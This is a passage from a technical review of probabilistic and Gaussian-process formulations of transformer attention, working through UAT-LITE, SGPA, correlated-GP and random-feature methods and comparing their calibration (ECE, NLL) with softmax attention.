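The methods so far require training, but *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) changes only how a trained classifier makes predictions. It keeps dropout on and runs each input through the network ten times. After each pass, it updates an estimate of how much each token's embedding, its initial vector, has varied between passes. In the next pass, it multiplies each attention score by $\exp(-\lambda u)$, where $u$ is the estimated variation and $\lambda$ is a constant. The output scores, averaged over the ten passes, determine the prediction.

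In the default version of Hossain and colleagues' method, $u$ is the variation of the query's token, so every score for that query shrinks by the same factor. This has the same effect as raising the query's temperature, whereas they describe the method as reducing the attention paid to unstable tokens. If $\lambda u=0.5$, the temperature rises by a factor of 1.65 and the weights in the example flatten to 0.543, 0.296 and 0.161.

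Another version does use the variation of each key's token, but it can raise the weight of an unstable token instead of lowering it. Subtracting 3 from the example scores gives $-1$, $-2$ and $-3$ and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. If the third token is unstable and $\lambda u=0.5$, its score rises from $-3$ to $-1.82$ and its weight from 0.090 to 0.244.

The main tests asked whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). The ECE, in percent, was:

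| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| UAT-LITE | 16.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, same dropout rates as UAT-LITE | 18.6 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 16.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

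The abstract gives an average reduction of about 20%, but the reduction calculated from these averages is 10%. Hossain and colleagues argue that the change to attention matters because dropout at the same rates did not help without it. But ten-pass Monte Carlo dropout beat UAT-LITE on all three tasks without changing attention. Replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process gave the lowest average ECE, 1.0%, although Hossain and colleagues caution that this result can depend on implementation details.

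Temperature scaling does not change how predictions rank by confidence in a two-way choice, so another method could still separate right answers from wrong ones better, but UAT-LITE did not. The comparison used the average error rate as the model answers more and more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. This was 0.148 for UAT-LITE and 0.145 for the unchanged model on MNLI, and 0.318 and 0.319 on SQuAD 2.0.

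Hossain and colleagues also tested on four less familiar datasets. UAT-LITE with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone on only one of them, HANS, where every method was right less than half the time at a two-way choice.

Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with the main ones. UAT-LITE's ECE on SQuAD 2.0 is 16.5% in the main comparison, 6.4% to 7.0% in a test of different settings, and 33% in a diagnostic test where accuracy was close to 50%. The measure of token variation also seems noisy. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant should barely change which tokens vary most, but the rank correlation between the measurements before and after was only 0.10 to 0.23.

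The ten passes took 22.7 times as long as one ordinary pass, while temperature scaling added less than a millisecond. Hossain and colleagues accept that temperature scaling is better for calibrating predictions on familiar data. They recommend using UAT-LITE either offline or only on doubtful inputs, and value it for the information it gives about individual tokens.

### A posterior over weights or an average of noisy predictions

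Averaging noisy predictions lowers confidence whatever the noise represents. If a classifier's log odds for a label are 3, its probability is 0.953. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the log odds lowers the average probability to about 0.87, as temperature scaling would at a temperature of 1.6. Lowering confidence in this way improves the ECE of an overconfident model. UAT-LITE averages scores instead of probabilities, so symmetric noise in the final scores would cancel out. Its gains must therefore come from how dropout and flatter attention change the average scores.

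A distribution over weights offers more than a temperature only if, among inputs with the same confidence, its spread is larger for those the model is more likely to get wrong. Two results suggest that it is. Heo and colleagues found lower ECE with input-dependent noise than with fixed noise on all six tasks, and belief networks had lower ECE than the fixed-$k$ method in all 12 comparisons. But the differences in Heo and colleagues' tests were often smaller than the variation between random splits, and belief networks also changed the architecture and raised accuracy.

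A stricter test would give each input the noise level of another input with similar confidence, apply temperature scaling to the original and shuffled versions, and compare their NLL. Liang and colleagues used a similar shuffling control for routing entropy. No published study of random attention weights appears to have included such a control.

It is also doubtful whether the distributions in these methods are posteriors. A posterior over the weights depends on the right answer, which is unknown at test time. The equations of Bayesian attention modules therefore imply that the weights for a new input should follow the prior, but the method draws them from the Weibull distribution. Fan and colleagues consider this distribution's availability at test time an advantage. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could approximate the posterior without using the answer, because the input contains information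 about the answer. Their argument is reasonable when the input nearly determines the answer, but it is weakest for ambiguous inputs, where uncertainty matters most.

Variational inference can also underfit, as Deng and colleagues' Dirichlet model did. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the noisy gradients that Dirichlet draws give. Their own method, Bayesian attention modules, reached a BLEU score of 33.81 on the same translation data, compared with 30.05 for the Dirichlet model and 32.77 for ordinary attention. But Deng and colleagues also tried two distributions that avoid the gradient problem, and both still underfit. The prior in Bayesian attention modules may be too weak to cause underfitting, since the translation experiment set $\beta$ to one millionth, which makes the gamma distribution extremely wide.

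The models tested are also small by current standards. The largest is a version of BERT with 335 million parameters, and UAT-LITE raised its ECE by 13%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the added noise may disrupt attention patterns that are already stable in larger models. They did not test models that generate text.

Random weights also do not solve the problem of distant queries. For the query $(20,10)$ from the mixture-model example, Bayesian attention modules with $k=10$ would still give the first key almost all the weight, and that weight would vary between draws by less than 0.00001. The noise multiplies each $e^{s_j}$ by a factor that does not depend on distance, so it barely matters when the scores are far apart. Uncertainty that grows with distance from the keys must come from something other than the ratios between scores, which is one reason to place it on the head's output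 instead.

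## Attention as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Conditioning it on known values at some inputs gives a mean and a variance at every other input. If the keys are the inputs and the values are the observations, the mean at the query resembles the output of an attention head, and the variance grows as the query moves away from the keys. The uncertainty therefore applies to the head's output instead of its weights. Standard attention matches kernel regression, an older method that gives no variance. To get a variance, researchers have changed the softmax, the query and key matrices and the role of the values. In several of these designs, the variance no longer measures how far the query is from the keys in its context.

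### Attention as kernel regression

Kernel regression estimates a function at a new point by averaging its values at known points, with more weight on points similar to the new one. The statisticians Nadaraya and Watson proposed it independently in 1964. With a kernel $\kappa$ that scores similarity, the estimate at a query $q$ is

$$\hat f(q)=\sum_j\frac{\kappa(q,k_j)}{\sum_r\kappa(q,k_r)}\,v_j$$

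Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that attention has this form if $\kappa(q,k)=\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. In their account, the mask of a language model only selects which keys enter the sums. Other kernels then give other kinds of attention. The squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 is

$$\kappa(x,x')=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|x-x'\|^2\right)$$

For the query $(2,1)$ and the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, the Gaussian kernel's values are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.082, the same as the likelihoods in the Gaussian mixture. The attention weights, 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, are therefore the mixture's posterior probabilities under an equal prior.

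But kernel regression assumes that all the values come from one smooth function, so no key is the source, and a weight is only a share in a local average. The method also doesn't indicate how good the average is. For the query $(20,10)$, it puts 0.99995 of the weight on the first key, as the mixture does.

### The inverse and the variance

GP regression uses the same kernel, but as a covariance. Before any observations, the function has mean 0 and variance $\kappa(x,x)=1$ at every point, and its values at $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $\kappa(x,x')$. Mahfoozi and colleagues treat the keys as the training inputs, each value as the function at its key plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the queries as the test points.

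With a single key, the value has variance $1+\sigma^2$ and covariance $\kappa(q,k)$ with the function at the query. Gaussian conditioning then gives a posterior mean of $\kappa(q,k)\,v/(1+\sigma^2)$ and a posterior variance of $1-\kappa(q,k)^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. With only the example's first key and a noise variance of 0.1, the key's weight would be 0.334 and the posterior variance 0.877.

For several keys, let $\mathbf{k}_q$ be the list of similarities between the query and the keys, $K$ the matrix of similarities among the keys, and $\mathbf{v}$ the list of values. Then

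$$m(q)=\mathbf{k}_q^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{v},\qquad s^2(q)=\kappa(q,q)-\mathbf{k}_q^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_q$$

In the example,

$$K+\sigma^2I=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.368&0.607\\0.368&1.1&0.607\\0.607&0.607&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights on the three values are 0.417, 0.099 and −0.210. The variance is 0.850. The table compares the two methods at three queries.

| Query | Kernel regression weights | GP weights | GP variance |
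|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first key | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 | 0.869, 0.006, 0.069 | 0.087 |
| (2, 1) | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.417, 0.099, −0.210 | 0.850 |
| (20, 10) | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |

At the longest query, the similarities are about $10^{-100}$, so the GP returns its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. The softmax does not revert to a prior in this way.

One of the GP's weights is negative, and for the query $(2,1)$ they sum to 0.306, so they are not probabilities. If all three values were 1, kernel regression would return 1, but the GP would return 0.306, because the evidence is weak and the prior mean is 0. The third weight is negative because the third key lies behind the other two as seen from the query. If that key's value rises and the other two stay the same, the function must be falling in the direction of the query, so the prediction drops.

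The inverse also corrects for repeated keys. Suppose the first key and its value appear twice, as they might if a document repeats a sentence. In kernel regression, the total weight rises from 0.629 for one copy to 0.772 for two. In the GP, it rises from 0.417 to just 0.446, because a second reading at the same place only reduces the noise a little.

The GP variance $s^2(q)$ does not depend on the values. At $(2,1)$ it is 0.850 whether the values are 1, 0 and 0 or all equal. In the mixture model with an equal prior, the variance of the head's output is 0.233 in the first case and 0 in the second, because it measures disagreement between the possible sources. The GP variance measures only how well the keys cover the neighbourhood of the query, so it can fall even when the evidence conflicts. For example, a query that coincides with one key has a variance of 0.091, and adding a second key at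 the same place with the opposite value lowers it to 0.048. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ could in principle reflect such conflicts, but training fits one number for all contexts.

### Why a standard head has no Gaussian process

A covariance kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. The second condition means that no weighted sum of function values has a negative variance. If two points each had a similarity of 1 with themselves and 2 with each other, the difference between their function values would have a variance of $1+1-2\times2=-2$, which is impossible.

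Standard attention does not meet these conditions. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, the score of token A's query with token B's key generally differs from the score of B's query with A's key. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric kernel, including indefinite ones. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they use "kernel" more loosely than the strict definition allows.

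Dividing by the row sum also destroys any symmetry in the kernel. With the squared-exponential kernel, a query at the first key gives the third key a weight of 0.307, but a query at the third key gives the first a weight of 0.274. A matrix of softmax weights is therefore not a covariance matrix in general, so a GP version of attention has to omit the softmax.

### Absorbing the inverse into the values

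Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, found a way to match attention to a GP without computing the inverse in the mean. They start from kernel attention, which multiplies the values by raw similarities and doesn't divide by their sum, and compare it with a sparse GP. A sparse GP summarises its data by the function's values at a small set of inducing points $Z$. Variational inference approximates the posterior of those values by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, and both are free parameters that training adjusts. The match takes three steps:

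1. The sparse GP's mean at inputs $X$ is $K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu$.
2. Let the queries be the inputs $X$ and the keys be the inducing points $Z$, so that the mean becomes $K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}\mu$.
3. Define the values as $v=K_{kk}^{-1}\mu$. The mean is then $K_{qk}v$, which is kernel attention.

Each dimension of the head's output has its own GP, with a separate $v$ and $S$ but the same kernel. In the example, the weights are the raw similarities 0.368, 0.135 and 0.082, which are positive but sum to 0.585. The values are now coefficients instead of observations. If they are 1, 0 and 0, the GP's mean at the three keys is $K_{kk}v=(1,\,0.368,\,0.607)$.

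Like the mixture identity, this equivalence holds for trained and random heads alike. As long as the keys differ from each other, any list of values equals $K_{kk}^{-1}\mu$ for some $\mu$, namely $\mu=K_{kk}v$. The equivalence gives a GP that has the right mean, but the mean alone leaves the variance open. The sparse GP's covariance is

$$\Sigma=K_{qq}-K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}(K_{kk}-S)K_{kk}^{-1}K_{kq}$$

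For the query $(2,1)$, this gives a variance of 0.82 if $S$ is zero, 0.85 if $S$ is the exact posterior covariance for a noise variance of 0.1, and 1 if $S=K_{kk}$. The head's output is the same in all three cases.

The exact GP also allows different variances for the same outputs. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues, 2025) sets the observations to $(K+\sigma^2I)v$, so the inverse cancels and the posterior mean is again kernel attention for every noise variance $\sigma^2$. In the example, the variance at the first key is 0.087 if $\sigma^2=0.1$ and 0.444 if $\sigma^2=1$, with identical outputs. Calibration therefore depends on how training sets $S$ or $\sigma^2$.

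Chen and Li call their method sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA). It keeps the values as a learned projection of the tokens, the separate heads and the matrix that combines them, which is convenient because a weighted sum of GPs is again a GP. It changes three other parts of standard attention:

- A symmetric kernel replaces the softmax, so the weights for a query no longer sum to one.
- One matrix produces both the queries and the keys.
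- Each head passes on a random draw from its Gaussian instead of a fixed vector, and the network averages its final predictions over several draws.

Because the GPs in each layer take samples from the layer below as inputs, Chen and Li describe the whole network as a sparse deep GP. Training maximises the expected log probability of the right answer minus a KL term for each head. The KL terms keep the distribution at the inducing points close to the prior.

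The choice of kernel affects whether the variance behaves as in the table. For images, Chen and Li use a squared-exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension, and a token far from all others has the prior variance. For text, they use an exponential of the dot product. With unit scales, the prior variance is $\exp(\|q\|^2)$, which is 148 for the query $(2,1)$ and about $10^{217}$ for $(20,10)$. Uncertainty before any observations therefore depends mainly on the length of the query vector.

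### When every query is also a key

In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same tokens. If one matrix produces both, each query coincides with its own key, so the far query in the example can't occur. This greatly affects the variance.

In the exact GP, every token has at least one observation at its own location, so its variance can't exceed $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, or 0.091 for a noise variance of 0.1, however unfamiliar the token is. If the same token appears ten times, the limit falls to 0.0099. The variance distinguishes tokens that resemble others in the sequence from tokens that don't. In one test by Mahfoozi and colleagues, noise in 12 of an image's 256 patches raised the variance mainly around those patches. But an input whose tokens are all unfamiliar and similar to each other would have a low variance throughout.

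For the version that Chen and Li call standard SGPA, the formula collapses. All the similarity matrices are the same matrix $K$, so

$$\Sigma=K-KK^{-1}(K-S)K^{-1}K=S$$

The network sets the variance of a head's output directly, as $S$. Since the keys change with every input, $S$ has to change too. Chen and Li consider predicting it from the tokens with a linear layer. Only the KL term in the training objective would then connect the variance to the distances between tokens.

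Chen and Li reject standard SGPA because of its cost. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, each head has to invert a $T\times T$ matrix for every input, which takes time proportional to $T^3$, and it needs on the order of $T^2$ extra parameters. In practice they use decoupled SGPA, which adds a set of $M_g$ "global" keys. These are learned vectors that stay the same for every input. The variance uses only the global keys:

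$$\Sigma=K_{qq}-K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}(K_{gg}-S_g)K_{gg}^{-1}K_{gq}$$

The matrix $K_{gg}$ doesn't depend on the input, so one inversion serves a whole batch. The time per sequence falls to the order of $T^2M_g$, plus $M_g^3$ once per batch for the inversion. The number of extra parameters falls to the order of $M_g^2$. Chen and Li found that an $M_g$ of about the average sequence length divided by the number of heads was usually enough.

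A token's variance is now high if it is unlike the global keys, which training can place where tokens commonly fall. The variance can therefore flag a token unlike the training data, which the exact version with tied projections cannot do. But it doesn't depend on the context, so it doesn't show whether the head has found what the query needs. For example, if there is one global key at $(2,1)$ and $S_g=0.1$, the query $(2,1)$ has a variance of 0.1 whether the context holds a perfect match or no key within ten units.

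The global keys also change the mean, so decoupled SGPA is no longer plain kernel attention:

$$m=K_{qk}v-K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}K_{gk}v+K_{qg}v_g$$

The second term removes the part of the context's contribution that the global keys can represent, and the third adds a learned contribution with its own values $v_g$. For a query exactly at a global key, the first two terms cancel and the output is the same in every context. In the example with one global key at $(2,1)$, the head would return $v_g$ regardless of the three keys.

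### Unequal queries and keys

If queries and keys share a single matrix, the similarity between two tokens is the same in both directions. But a pronoun may need to attend to its noun without the noun attending to the pronoun. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Tsai and colleagues report that symmetric kernels performed similarly to asymmetric ones on translation and sequence prediction, but Bui and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that asymmetric kernels tend to do better.

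The restriction is also stronger than GP regression requires. Chen and Li tie the two matrices to get a valid kernel on the tokens, where every token has one location. One can instead place the GP on the space that contains the queries and keys. The kernel is then symmetric on that space, and the query can be anywhere, as in the three-key example, where no key is at the query's location, $(2,1)$. The derivation of kernel attention as a sparse GP mean does not assume that queries and keys coincide.

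Two designs drop the restriction in more elaborate ways. *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces KEP-SVGP, which uses two GPs for each attention matrix. According to *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), the covariances come from the products $K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}$ and $K_{qk}^{\top}K_{qk}$, which are symmetric and positive semi-definite for any matrix $K_{qk}$.

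These products treat two queries as alike if they match the same keys, and two keys as alike if the same queries match them, which is different from comparing the two vectors directly. For example, if one query has similarities of 1 and 2 with two keys, and another has 0 and 1, the covariance between the queries is $1\times0+2\times1=2$.

The design also reduces computation. A singular value decomposition expresses $K_{qk}$ as a sum of patterns, each with a direction among the queries, a direction among the keys and a strength. Chen and colleagues replace the inducing points with the $s$ strongest patterns. Along these directions the covariance matrix is diagonal, so inverting it takes $s$ divisions instead of a number of steps proportional to $s^3$. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The network learns the directions through an extra term in its loss.

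Bui and colleagues keep the usual queries and keys and connect them through a hidden function $z_o$ drawn from a GP. The function over queries is $z_o$ evaluated at the query vectors, times a constant, and the function over keys is $z_o$ at the key vectors, times another. To predict the first from the second, they go through the values of $z_o$ at a set of latent inputs, which in practice are a linear projection of the tokens:

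$$m=K_{qo}(K_o+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{ok}(K_k+\sigma^2I)^{-1}z$$

If the values are $v=(K_k+\sigma^2I)^{-1}z$, they include the last inverse, and the rest of the expression multiplies them as an attention matrix would. This matrix doesn't have to be symmetric.

Unequal queries and keys don't require latent inputs. Under the definitions of Bui and colleagues, the two functions are jointly Gaussian because both consist of scaled values of the same GP at different points, although they write otherwise. The ordinary formulas for $m(q)$ and $s^2(q)$ therefore apply directly, with the scaling constants in the covariances. Going through the latent inputs smooths the values twice. If the latent inputs are the three keys of the example and both constants are 1, this changes the weights for the query $(2,1)$ from 0.417, 0.099 and −0.210 to 0.349, 0.074 and −0.139.

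The network passes only the mean to the next layer, whereas SGPA passes a random sample. Bui and colleagues instead use the uncertainty in training, adding a penalty when the GP assigns low probability to the head's own output and observations. They choose the size of this penalty using held-out data. The observations come from the network itself, so the penalty encourages internal consistency, and any improvement in the calibration of the final predictions would be indirect. Their calculation also replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. This would be correct if the functions over queries and keys were independent, but the model is designed to correlate them.

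For a sequence of $L$ tokens, exact correlated attention inverts two $L \times L$ matrices, so its running time grows as $L^3$. A sparse version with $m$ inducing points reduces this to the order of $m^3+L^2m$. For image classification, Bui and colleagues used 16 inducing points for sequences of 64 tokens.

### Linear cost with random features

Mahfoozi and colleagues approximate the kernel itself instead of using inducing points. Any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, such as the squared-exponential, is an average of cosines of that difference at random frequencies. With $M/2$ sampled frequencies, cosines and sines give each token a vector $\phi$ of $M$ features, and the dot product of two such vectors estimates the kernel. Their method, random Fourier feature Gaussian process attention (RFF-GPA), uses these estimates in the GP formulas.

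If $\Phi$ is the matrix of feature vectors for the keys, then $K\approx\Phi\Phi^{\top}$, and an algebraic identity named after Woodbury turns the inverse of an $L\times L$ matrix into the inverse of an $M\times M$ matrix. The variance becomes

$$s^2(q)\approx\sigma^2\,\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\phi(q)$$

Computing $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes time proportional to $LM^2$, which is linear in the sequence length $L$ because $M$ doesn't depend on $L$. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 32 frequencies per head, so $M=64$. In a test of a single attention layer on a 24 GB GPU, sparse correlated attention ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens and SGPA beyond 1,024, while the random-feature methods ran at 4,096, the longest length tested.

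| Design | Time for a sequence of $L$ tokens | What the variance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $L^2$ | No variance |
| Exact GP | $L^3$ | Keys in the context |
| Standard SGPA | $L^3$ | A covariance the network predicts from the tokens |
| Decoupled SGPA | $L^2M_g$, plus a shared $M_g^3$ | Learned global keys |
| KEP-SVGP | Linear in $L$ | Fitted distributions along the strongest patterns |
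| Correlated GP | $L^3$ | Keys and latent inputs |
| Sparse correlated GP | $m^3+L^2m$ | Keys, latent inputs and inducing points |
| RFF-GPA | $LM^2$ | Keys in the context, through $M$ features |

The approximation weakens the link between a query's variance and its distance from the keys. With 32 frequencies, the estimate of a similarity of 0.368 in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the estimate of a similarity near zero varies randomly between roughly −0.25 and 0.25. More importantly, a sequence of 256 tokens has more keys than there are feature dimensions, of which there are 64. If the keys spread evenly over those dimensions, $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is 4 times the identity matrix, and with a noise variance of 0.1 every query gets a variance of $0.1/4.1=0.024$, whereas the exact GP would give a distant query a variance of 1. When queries and keys coincide, the average variance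 over the tokens of a sequence also can't exceed $\sigma^2M/L$, so it tends to shrink as the input gets longer. Training can compensate by raising $\sigma^2$, but that also raises the variance for familiar tokens.

Training treats the random frequencies as a hidden variable with a Gaussian prior whose mean and variances the network learns. Mahfoozi and colleagues set the approximate posterior over frequencies equal to this prior, so the KL term vanishes, as it did for the attention scores of Heo and colleagues. The training objective is then the expected log probability of the right answer over the random frequencies and head outputs. In Mahfoozi and colleagues' experiments, a more flexible posterior drifted back to the prior and made training less stable.

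The draws use a separate random number for each token and ignore the covariances between tokens. In the GP, two identical tokens have the same function value, so they also have the same error. With independent draws, the errors differ and partly cancel when a later layer averages over tokens. If 100 identical tokens each have a variance of 0.05, their average should also have a variance of 0.05, but with independent draws it has 0.0005. The uncertainty in the final prediction can therefore be smaller than the variances of the individual tokens imply.

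Mahfoozi and colleagues also combine random features with the correlated GP of Bui and colleagues to allow unequal queries and keys. Their variance for this version measures how well the latent inputs determine the function at the query. It omits the uncertainty about the function at the latent inputs themselves, and that uncertainty depends on the keys. Suppose the query and one latent input are both at $(20,10)$. With exact kernels, the shortened formula gives a variance of 0.091, while the full formula of Bui and colleagues gives 0.917, because the three keys provide no information about that point.

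Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Spectral Kernel Learning for Nonstationary Attention*, use random features without producing a variance. They learn a flexible distribution of frequencies but keep kernel regression, which divides by the sum of the similarities. Since sines and cosines can be negative, that sum can be close to zero or negative. They therefore make the features positive, but the dot products are then no longer unbiased estimates of the original kernel. The GP formulas avoid this difficulty because they don't divide by a sum of similarities and they allow negative weights.

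### The limit of infinitely wide networks

Attention also leads to a GP in untrained networks. In a very wide network with random parameters, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian. As the width goes to infinity, the network's outputs across inputs follow a GP. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) shows when this holds for attention.

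A single head with the standard scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ does not have a Gaussian output, however wide it is. The number of tokens stays finite, so the matrix of attention weights remains random, and all the dimensions of the output share it. Suppose that a head attends to two keys whose values are independent with variance 1. If the random query and key matrices give equal weights, the output has a variance of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. If they put all the weight on one key, the variance is 1. The output therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not Gaussian. A network with many heads sums many independent draws of this kind, and Hron and colleagues prove that the sum converges to a GP as the number of heads grows.

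Dividing the scores by $d_k$ instead of its square root makes a single wide head Gaussian. But with independent query and key matrices, all the scores then tend to zero, and the head averages the values with equal weights. Under the standard scaling, the GP's kernel has no closed formula because of the softmax, so in much of their work Hron and colleagues replaced the softmax with the raw scores, which can be negative.

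This GP is a distribution over functions from a whole input, such as an image, to the network's output, and its uncertainty comes from the network's random parameters. It is conditioned on labelled training examples, whereas SGPA and RFF-GPA treat the tokens of a single input as their data. The attention weights do not appear in the result, because the kernel averages over all the weights that random heads could produce. In a related limit, for infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent on a squared error, the spread of the GP reflects how predictions vary with the random initial parameters.

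Hron and colleagues measured the kernels' accuracy as classifiers. Their best kernel correctly classified 80.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier kernel of this type. This limit does not give a variance for a particular trained head, because real transformers have a small number of heads and change a great deal during training.

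## Calibration of Gaussian-process attention compared with softmax attention

Because nobody can observe the true output of an attention head, researchers judge GP attention by the calibration of the network's final predictions. In small networks trained from scratch, GP attention usually has lower ECE and NLL than softmax attention. Its advantage over softmax attention with temperature scaling is smaller and varies by dataset. The few comparisons that separate possible causes suggest that the new kernel and the averaging over random passes matter more than the variance.

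### How overconfident softmax transformers are

Research on GP attention starts from the claim that transformers are overconfident. Mahfoozi and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) for this, but that study mainly found that the newest image classifiers it compared, especially vision transformers and other networks without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also held up better than that of older networks as models grew and data shifted. More recently, Mattei and Loureiro described language models as roughly calibrated until reinforcement learning disrupts their calibration.

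The transformers in the GP experiments are much smaller and start from random parameters, and they are often badly overconfident. Chen and Li trained a five-layer vision transformer with softmax attention on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 600 epochs. It classified 74.4% of the test images correctly, but its NLL was 2.294, barely better than the 2.303 a classifier would get by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. On CIFAR-100, a six-layer network classified 48.9% correctly and had an NLL of 5.77, worse than the 4.61 that equal probabilities would give.

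Overfitting explains much of this. When Chen and Li trained the six-layer network on randomly altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images, it reached 89.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.607. How much GP attention improves calibration therefore depends partly on how badly the softmax baseline overfits.

### ECE over all classes

The ordinary ECE compares a classifier's confidence in its top class with how often that class is right. Chen and Li state that they instead computed ECE from the probabilities of all classes. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the remaining classes. The top class is right 70% of the time, and the remaining classes are equally common as the true answer when it is wrong. The result then depends on the number of classes:

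| Classes | Gap for the top class | Gap for each other class | Ordinary ECE | All-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

With $K$ classes, the all-class ECE in this example is the ordinary ECE times $2/K$. Real classifiers are less regular, so the conversion is rough. It puts Chen and Li's all-class ECE of 0.010 for SGPA on CIFAR-10 at an ordinary ECE of about 5%, and their 0.044 for softmax attention at about 22%.

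The ordinary ECE of softmax baselines on CIFAR-10 was 6.5% in Mahfoozi and colleagues' experiments, 12.5% in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, and roughly 22% in Chen and Li's experiments. These differences are as large as most of the gains from GP attention.

### SGPA on images and text

Chen and Li compared SGPA with softmax attention and with kernel attention, which replaces the softmax with a kernel but has no variance. They ran each experiment five times. For SGPA and Monte Carlo dropout, they averaged predictions over 10 random passes. On CIFAR-10 without altered copies of the images, the results were:

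| Network | Accuracy | NLL | All-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.4% | 2.294 | 0.044 |
| Kernel attention | 78.1% | 1.340 | 0.033 |
| Kernel attention with temperature scaling | 78.1% | 0.825 | 0.023 |
| Kernel attention with Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 0.779 | 0.016 |
| SGPA | 77.9% | 0.697 | 0.010 |
| Ensemble of kernel-attention networks | 82.4% | 0.693 | 0.011 |
| Ensemble of SGPA networks | 81.7% | 0.566 | 0.005 |

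SGPA had the lowest NLL of the single networks in the table and higher accuracy than softmax attention. But Chen and Li applied temperature scaling only to kernel attention, so the table doesn't show how SGPA compares with a temperature-scaled softmax network.

SGPA's lead shrank when the training data included altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, SGPA was less accurate than softmax attention (84.8% against 89.0%), though its NLL was still lower (0.449 against 0.607). On CIFAR-100, SGPA and temperature-scaled kernel attention had nearly the same NLL (1.449 and 1.451), a difference well within the variation between runs, and SGPA had the higher all-class ECE.

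The two text tasks each have two classes, so their all-class ECE is essentially the same as ordinary ECE. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a one-layer transformer with softmax attention had an ECE of 5.5%, compared with 2.9% for kernel attention with dropout and 2.2% for SGPA. The published row for temperature scaling repeats the accuracy, NLL and ECE of the unscaled kernel network to four decimal places, so it is weak evidence of what temperature scaling can do on this task.

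On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, SGPA lowered the NLL from 1.898 to 0.907 and the ECE from 26.5% to 20.8%, but dropout did almost as well, with 0.912 and 21.1%. All of these NLLs are worse than the 0.693 that a model would get by predicting 50% every time. The only method that beat 0.693 fits a Gaussian to the parameters of the last layer and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Its NLL was 0.602 and its ECE 2.4%, but on IMDB it raised the ECE from 5.2% to 19.1%.

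### RFF-GPA and temperature scaling

Mahfoozi and colleagues did include temperature-scaled softmax attention when they tested RFF-GPA. Every network had five layers, vectors of length 128 and four heads. They trained each one with five random seeds, used the ordinary ECE with 15 bins, and averaged the GP methods over 10 samples. These are the averages on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
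|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.715 | 0.837 | 0.065 |
| Softmax attention with temperature scaling | 0.715 | 0.814 | 0.062 |
| Softmax attention with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.064 |
| SGPA | 0.665 | 0.948 | 0.025 |
| RFF-GPA | 0.759 | 0.713 | 0.046 |
| RFF-CGP (unequal queries and keys) | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.066 |

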